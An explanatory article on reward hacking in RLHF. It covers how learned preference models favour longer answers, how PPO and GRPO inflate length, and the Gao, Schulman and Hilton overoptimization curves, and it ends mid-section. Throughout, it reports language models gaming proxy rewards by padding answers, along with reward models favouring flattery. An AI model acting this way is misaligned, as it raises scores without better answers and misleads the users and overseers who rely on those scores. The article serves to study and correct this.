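# Reward hacking of learned preference models on tasks without checkable answers: how answers grow longer, and what delays it

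## Training a language model on a learned score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule. People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model is then trained to raise the preference model's score. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one stage of post-training, the series of steps that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Because the preference model only approximates what people want, a language model trained against it for long enough can learn to get high scores without giving better answers, often by writing at great length. This is called reward hacking, and it is especially hard to prevent in conversation, advice and creative writing, where no answer key exists to correct the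 score.

### From two answers to one number

Suppose a user writes: "My friend's dog died yesterday. What should I text her?" The language model that receives this prompt has already learned, by imitating sample answers, to reply to a request instead of continuing the text. Researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt, so sampling from it twice usually gives two different answers. Answer A is a three-sentence message with condolences and an offer to come round that evening. Answer B opens with remarks on the nature of grief, goes through its stages and ends with a list of coping strategies. A human rater reads both and picks A.

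The rater records only that pick, not the reason for it or how much better A seemed, and another rater might well have chosen B. Developers collect such picks in bulk. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed.

The next step turns the picks into a score. The usual tool is a scalar reward model: a language model with a small extra layer on top, which takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). (Generative reward models, which reason in text before they judge, are an alternative.) To connect the numbers to the picks, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

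$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts that 73 out of 100 raters would pick A. Equal scores would give 0.50, and a three-point gap would give 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over the dataset. The rater's pick of A adds 0.31 to that sum. A pick of B would have added 1.31 and led to a larger correction to the two scores.

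Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both gives 102.0 and 101.0, and the probability is still 0.73, because for any constant C

$$(r(x,A) + C) - (r(x,B) + C) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that C may even change from prompt to prompt, so many different reward models fit the same picks equally well. The scores therefore have no absolute zero. A message that scores 2.0 is rated above one that scores 1.0 on the same prompt, but both could be poor. Scores also can't be compared across prompts, so a 5.0 on a question about tax doesn't outrank a 2.0 on a question about grief. This makes it harder to combine several reward models, since each may have a different C. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in every pair towards a sum of zero.

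### Raising the score

Once the reward model is in place, the language model starts to train against it. For each prompt, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty on drift, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

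$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. An answer that the policy writes four times as often as the reference counts as log 4 in the average, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is largest where the policy favours text that the reference would hardly ever write, such as the repetition and stray characters that unchecked training can produce.

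The coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, set β to 0.04, as did *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model on mathematics problems. The objective has an exact solution, restated in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For the two condolence messages, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of e^((2.0 − 1.0)/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and e^25, or about 72 billion, when β is 0.04.

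No real training run gets that far, but the arithmetic shows that a penalty of this size gives little protection against a confident mistake. If the reward model gives some kind of answer an extra point, deserved or not, the objective favours writing almost nothing else. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly note that the penalty can limit reward hacking by keeping the policy close to the model it started from, but does not correct the reward model's errors.

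Many RLHF systems pursue this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The algorithm samples answers, scores them and compares the results with the predictions of a value model, a separate network typically about as large as the policy. The advantage is the result minus the prediction. PPO makes tokens (the word pieces the model builds text from) more likely where the advantage is positive and less likely where it is negative. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, that token no longer contributes to updates from the same batch of answers.

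Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and measures each answer against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four condolence messages score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so their advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Adding 100 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO suits scores that have no fixed zero. *DeepSeekMath* cites the training of reward models on comparisons as a reason to compare answers within a group.

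However, dividing by the standard deviation means that the advantages would be the same even if the gaps between the four scores were ten times smaller. Training can therefore push the model just as strongly towards whichever message happens to score slightly higher, even when all four are about equally good.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without any reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. The weights of the language model stay as they were. The distribution of answers that users see does shift, though, and researchers express the shift in KL divergence so that they can set it beside the drift of a trained policy:

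$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the right-hand side, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives log n from the factor n and −(n−1)/n from the factor u^(n−1).

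The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Once n is past the first few answers, each doubling adds a little under 0.7 nats, so even a search that takes a lot of compute changes the distribution only modestly.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though much of the literature treats it as an equality. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The two agree closely when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. Free-text answers usually meet that condition unless they are very short, so the formula is a fair guide for the tasks considered here. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same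 bound by a different method.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

The training described so far does not require the score to come from a learned model. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. A short program can extract the final number from the model's reply and return a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, so extra working or a warmer tone does not raise the reward.

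Such tasks are verifiable, even when they have no single right answer. There are many ways to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, for example, and a set of unit tests can check any of them. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimization in these domains and notes that many developers now switch off the KL penalty when they train on them. That slightly overrates the tests, because a function that only stored the right outputs for 0, 1 and 10 would pass all three checks in Lambert's Fibonacci example. But a programmer can find and close this gap between the check and the goal by writing more tests.

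Writing the message to the grieving friend is a non-verifiable task, meaning that no program or answer key can decide whether an answer is right. Most people would still agree that a joke about getting a new dog is a bad idea, but they would agree much less about whether to mention a memory of the dog or how long the text should be. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists coherence, creativity, utility and impact among the criteria for such tasks, and notes that existing approaches largely rely on scalar or generative reward models to judge them.

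The difference also shows up in GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how the advantages shrink towards zero when most answers in a group receive the same reward, so the group contributes almost nothing to the update. With rewards of 1 and 0 this happens often, for example whenever every answer is correct. A scalar reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so the policy learns from its ranking even when a thoughtful person would see no difference in quality.

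### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. Developers want quality, which they can't measure directly, so experimenters use a second score, called the gold reward, to stand in for it. The gold reward often comes from a much larger reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for instance, a model with 70 billion parameters provides the gold reward and also the preference labels for training proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made a similar comparison between proxy and gold scores.

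In this arrangement, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the experimenter can measure exactly how far a proxy departs from them. But the gold model is still a learned model and can make errors. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained policies with a larger reward model and worried that it might share the smaller models' errors, since all had been trained on the same data. They therefore added a second judge, a separate language model that had not been trained on that data.

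The proxy and gold rewards can diverge, as in this invented example. A reward model gives slightly higher scores to longer answers. Early in training, the policy's condolence messages grow from one curt line to four kind sentences. The proxy reward rises from 1.0 to 2.0, and the gold reward also rises. Later, the policy adds a paragraph on the stages of grief, a list of helplines and a closing poem. The proxy reward rises to 3.0, but the gold reward falls below its starting point.

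The padding is reward hacking because it raises the proxy reward without improving the answer. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The padded messages would still score well on prompts the policy had never seen, because the fault is in the proxy reward.

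Eisenstein and colleagues show a wordy reply that doesn't respond to the user but still gets a positive score from every reward model in the group they tried. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model with PPO on WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long-form answers, the mean answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the mean reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25. Those figures alone don't show whether the extra tokens were useful to readers.

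## How a preference for long answers passes from the data to the model

The WebGPT run, in which answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens, was one of three that Singhal and colleagues used to find out where the extra length comes from. They measured the effect of length at each stage of RLHF: in the preference data, the reward model's scores and the trained policy's answers. They used small language models from 2023, with seven billion parameters, so the exact figures are dated, but answers still grow longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training lengthened the answers of the open model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of user requests.

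### A slight imbalance in the data

The preferences in the three datasets come from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations, and no person judged them. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the rejected one was written from a prompt with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

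In all three datasets, the preferred answer is somewhat more often the longer one. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also found that the preferred answer was longer in 58% of their test pairs, which came from dialogue data published by Anthropic. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

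Even a small imbalance in the data can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. Suppose a reward model's only input is which of two WebGPT answers is longer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its best fit to the data would give the longer answer a bonus of log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, which is small compared with the one-point gap between the two condolence messages. But the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.23/β), which is a factor of about 300 when β is 0.04. The resulting policy would almost never write the shorter answer, even though raters chose the longer one only 56 times in 100. Real training moves the policy in this direction but stops well before it gets that far.

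### What the reward model learns

The table follows the three datasets through the study.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length in the preference data (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Policy's mean answer length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
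| Policy's mean answer length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of many prompts, correlated length with reward within each prompt, and averaged the correlations. A value of 1 would mean that reward rises exactly linearly with length. On WebGPT the correlation was 0.72, although the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the comparisons. The reward model's accuracy there was only about six percentage points higher than that of always picking the longer answer.

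To see how the reward models came to favor length, the researchers trained each one for five passes over its data and tracked the gap between the two scores in every pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had hardly learned to tell the answers apart. The pairs with large gaps were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won. When a model scored a rejected answer much higher than the preferred one, the rejected answer was usually longer. A likely reason is that length is a weak clue on almost any prompt, whereas the qualities that make an answer good vary by question and are harder to learn from a single pick per pair.

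Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right in 80.7% of test pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but in only 56.9% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, so it did worse than chance when people had preferred the shorter answer, even though its overall accuracy was 66.4%.

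None of these figures shows that length itself raises the score, because longer answers may also be better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this more directly by asking a language model to make answers to 100 real user questions wordier but otherwise the same. The preference models they tested favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. However, the rewrites also added some information. In their published example, the rewrite of a short sentence on the benefits of exercise adds a recommended thirty minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, which some readers might reasonably want.

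The same researchers also compared reward models with people on five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This suggests that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their data, though the average doesn't measure length alone.

A reward model can also learn to prefer shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues trained one to recognise harmless answers, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is usually safe. PPO against that model did not lengthen the answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). An older model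 did no better than chance when the right answer was concise but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, sometimes erred the other way, scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one.

### What the policy does with it

As the table shows, PPO made the policies' answers longer than the average in the preference data. The data include some answers above that average, but fewer comparisons constrain the score at those lengths. Singhal and colleagues capped the WebGPT policy's answers at 156 tokens during PPO and allowed 256 in the evaluation. Its evaluation answers averaged 230 tokens, longer than any answer the reward model had scored during that PPO run. The policy had apparently learned to keep writing rather than to aim for a particular length. On Stack, the mean of 257 tokens was at the evaluation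 limit, so the policy might have written even more without it.

Some of the extra text was padding. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original model gave one sentence about muscle memory and posture. After PPO, it added that rolling over might be painful, that falling is a safety concern, that some people choose to lie still and that certain medical conditions cause movement. It then concluded that it was mostly a matter "of choice and comfort", which contradicts its opening explanation. But when asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the original model picked paper and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly picked iron and aluminium nails and went through the other options.

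### How much of the gain comes from length

To estimate how much of the increase in reward comes from writing more, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the mean reward before and after PPO within each bucket. They call the weighted average of these changes the non-length reward gain (NRG):

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\left(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

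Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b, counting those from before and after training, and the bars denote mean rewards. An invented example with three wide buckets and 100 answers at each stage shows how it works:

| Length | Answers before | Mean reward before | Answers after | Mean reward after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Medium | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
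| Long | 10 | 2.0 | 60 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The overall mean reward rises from 0.50 to 1.55, a gain of 1.05. The buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 answers, so the non-length gain, which comes from better scores at a given length, is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.0)/200 = 0.10, less than a tenth of the total. The rest comes from moving 50 answers from the short bucket to the long one.

In the real data, the non-length gain was 0.02 out of 0.82 on WebGPT (2%), 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD (27%), and 0.48 out of 0.89 on Stack (53%). Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already long before training, so the length limit left them little room to grow.

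The 2% figure is imprecise because ordinary PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the analysis on a policy trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers closer to their original lengths. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounts for more than four fifths of the gain on two of the three datasets. However, the method doesn't separate useful length from padding. If an answer gets longer because it covers a point that the original missed, the whole improvement counts as length.

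### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues next removed the learned reward model altogether and trained policies on length alone. The reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5, whatever it says. A panel of 12 simulated judges built on OpenAI's models then compared the results with the answers of the original model.

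The policy trained on length alone won about as many comparisons as ordinary PPO: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 64% against 63% on RLCD, and 59% against 58% on Stack. The WebGPT result is the most surprising, because the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. Ordinary PPO, which used the learned reward model, produced answers almost twice as long and won two percentage points more.

The judges may have liked long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their choices. The longest of eight answers from the original model was longer than the length-only policy's answer on both WebGPT and RLCD, yet it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training on length without a KL penalty also gave longer answers and lower win rates, at 53% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the policy had to add description to reach its target length.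 On this reading, the experiment shows that the learned reward added very little to what a token count and a KL penalty could achieve, not that the judges cared only about length.

### Attempts to break the link

The researchers also tried to stop answers from growing longer by changing PPO. On WebGPT, tripling the KL coefficient to 0.12 cut the mean answer to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's only 45% of the time. On RLCD, the same change didn't shorten answers at all. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward no longer rose. Discarding overlong answers during training worked only on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation did relatively well on WebGPT, with 128 tokens and a 49% win rate, but on RLCD the win rate fell to 41%. Every policy that trained successfully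 still wrote longer answers than the model it started from.

Changes to the reward model's training gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy on new pairs, followed by the correlation of reward with length.

| Reward model's training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Data balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
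| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Added pairs with off-topic answers | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the data meant dropping pairs until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, so longer answers winning more often can't be its only cause. The method with off-topic answers treated a rejected answer to the right question as better than a preferred answer to another question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, but the policy's answers still grew from 100 to 139 tokens.

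Balancing succeeded most clearly on Stack, where the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, well below its starting length of 203, and the judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Because the optimization method was the same as before, this is good evidence that the reward was driving the growth in length. Answers can also grow longer without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the preference pairs, lengthened answers on all three datasets, including from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

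### When length is a sign of quality

Some long answers deserve their higher score. Zhao and colleagues point out that people usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief and vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once the prompt and all the answer's other features are known. Adding an offer to come round makes a condolence message both longer and better, but the offer explains the improvement. If two messages make the same offer with the same warmth and one also has three sentences of filler, the extra length doesn't make that message better.

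In practice, nobody can list all the other features, and length is correlated with many of them. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to online posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Replies that took the writer's side were on average 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In that setting, a longer reply was somewhat more likely to be honest, so a reward model that ignored length would lose a little real information.

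Researchers can measure how much length helps on tasks with an answer key, but for tasks without one, such as writing condolence messages, they must first decide how to score the answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models on mathematics and programming with length controls of varying strength. Accuracy often rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On one set of competition problems, a four-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, but 19.5% with more than 12,000. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer to a problem more likely to be right, but it also made individual attempts vary more around that answer.

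### The shape of the preference

Many attempts to correct for length assume that each extra token adds the same amount to the score. Zhao and colleagues checked this by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from answer length alone. The predicted reward rose nearly linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that suits short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

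Policies keep producing longer answers even though the curve flattens early. This may be partly because the curve comes from one set of dialogues, and it could flatten later for long-form questions like those in WebGPT. The curve also averages over prompts, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, where even a slight advantage for longer answers can keep pushing the policy toward them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a more general explanation of why length matters so much. A scalar reward model compresses many features of quality, such as accuracy, relevance, tone and concision, into one number, so answers that differ in important ways can get the same score. The survey calls the traits that remain visible after this compression "survivor features". Length is one of them because it is easy to represent and correlates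 with quality in the data, while concision depends on what the question required. The policy can also add text more easily than it can improve the content, so training favours longer answers.

This would explain why a crude feature can outweigh subtle ones, but the survey presents the idea as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. Compression also can't be the whole explanation, because the harmlessness reward model reduced each answer to a single number too, yet it gave higher scores to shorter answers. The training data determine which features the model keeps and whether they raise or lower the score.

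### Growth caused by the optimiser

Answers can also grow when the reward has no preference for length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to the GRPO formula. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO updates the policy in the direction that increases

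$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i and A_i is its advantage. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token gets a weight of A_i/|y_i|. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens, training pushes down each of them with a weight of 0.01. If the other has 1,000 tokens, the weight is only 0.001. A long wrong answer is therefore discouraged ten times less per token than a short one. For right answers the effect is reversed, since the tokens of a short answer get the larger boost. The policy learns to be brief when it is right and to ramble when it is wrong.

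Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with both versions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward's rise slowed, answers kept growing with ordinary GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence that wrong answers are responsible for the growth, since a simpler training method gave longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

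*Cliff* (2026) concludes instead that GRPO lengthens answers only if the correct ones are already longer than the incorrect ones. The conclusions differ because the analysis in *Cliff* gives every token the full advantage of its answer, without dividing by the answer's length. The total push towards length is then the sum of A_i × |y_i| over the group, which is positive only when the better answers are longer. With 0-or-1 rewards this is harmless, because answers grow only where length goes together with correctness. With a learned reward, "better" means "scored higher". If the four condolence messages with advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82 had 200, 100, 50 and 50 tokens, the sum would be +244 and the policy would move towards longer messages, whether or not the long one deserved its score.

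### Telling the two causes apart

The most direct test is to keep the reward fixed and change only the loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, did this with a model that answers questions about images. Its answers grew under GRPO but shrank under GSPO, a variant that weights and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. The researchers attribute the shrinking to clipping, which removed more of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so the pull towards short right answers dominated. They consider GRPO's length bias fairly mild because right and wrong answers roughly balance. Length also depended on the data. Under GSPO, answers shrank when the model trained on one set of problems but grew when the researchers added a set that required more complex reasoning.

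The reverse test keeps the loss fixed and changes the reward. Best-of-n sampling suits this test because it doesn't train the policy, so any difference in length must come from the reward model. Zhao and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of eight answers from the same policy. The chosen answers averaged 148 tokens with an ordinary reward model and 125 with one they had corrected for length.

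A developer with only one training run can check which answers are growing. If the highest-scoring answers in each group are also the longest, the reward favours length. If mostly low-scoring answers are growing, and they keep growing after the reward has levelled off, the loss is a more likely cause.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by answer length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the original PPO formula does not contain it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used two years earlier. If the version they used had this flaw, it may have affected their answer lengths. But it can't have been the main reason their answers grew longer, because the same procedure produced no growth with the harmlessness reward and shorter answers with the balanced Stack data.

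The cause of the doubling in Qwen3-8B's answer length is harder to identify, because that run combined a learned reward with standard GRPO. When the researchers rescaled the reward to take length into account, answer length stayed almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens. This suggests that the reward caused the growth, but a reward that discourages length could also have offset a tendency of the GRPO loss to lengthen answers.

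## When rising reward stops meaning better answers

Some longer answers are better, so growth in length alone can't show when training has started to make answers worse. To find that point, researchers need a gold reward throughout the run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found an affordable way to get one, and researchers still use versions of it.

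### A large model in place of human raters

Paying people to judge enough answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored its answers with the gold model as well. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that varied it.

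As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This smooth pattern appears only in averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so its average score is more informative than its score for any one answer.

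### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from, and let R be the gain in gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two simple formulas fit their results:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

In both formulas, α describes how strongly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves away from its starting point. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per question, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning (RL) has an infinite slope at the very start of training, so it can't hold there.

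To find the peak for RL, set the derivative of R to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At the peak, the bracket in the formula equals β, so the gain there is βd*. The gain falls to zero at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

A small change in β can move the peak a long way because β is inside an exponential. In this invented example, α is 1 and a better reward model lowers β from 0.30 to 0.27.

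| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, β = 0.30 | Gold gain, β = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 25 | 2.59 | 2.83 |
| 10.3 | 106 | **3.09** | 3.82 |
| 14.9 | 223 | 2.82 | **4.03** |
| 20.0 | 400 | 2.03 | 3.82 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0.00 | 2.80 |

Lowering β by a tenth moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 14.9 and more than doubles the KL divergence there. In the PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the policy moves equally fast with both reward models, a peak at step 1,000 would shift to about step 1,450. With the better reward model, the gain still declines after the peak and falls to zero by d = 40.6.

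The peak in this example is also broad. With β at 0.30, the gold reward stays within about 3% of its maximum from d = 8 to d = 13. If the peak is at step 1,000, that range runs from about step 780 to step 1,260. An experimenter with noisy measurements could easily place the peak a few hundred steps too early or too late.

For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), which is less sensitive to β. With the same invented values, the peak moves only from d = 1.67 to d = 1.85. But because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, this small shift raises the best number of samples from 43 to 83.

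PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. Best-of-n sampling only picks from answers the original policy might give, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, though it can track the progress of either one. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

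### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models delayed the decline. In the PPO runs, the same α fit proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as parameter count grew. A larger proxy therefore improved the policy at about the same rate at first but kept improving it for longer.

More preference data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. The researchers found weak evidence that a proxy's error on new comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimization, whether more data or more parameters reduced that error.

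Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the effect of data in another way. They calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

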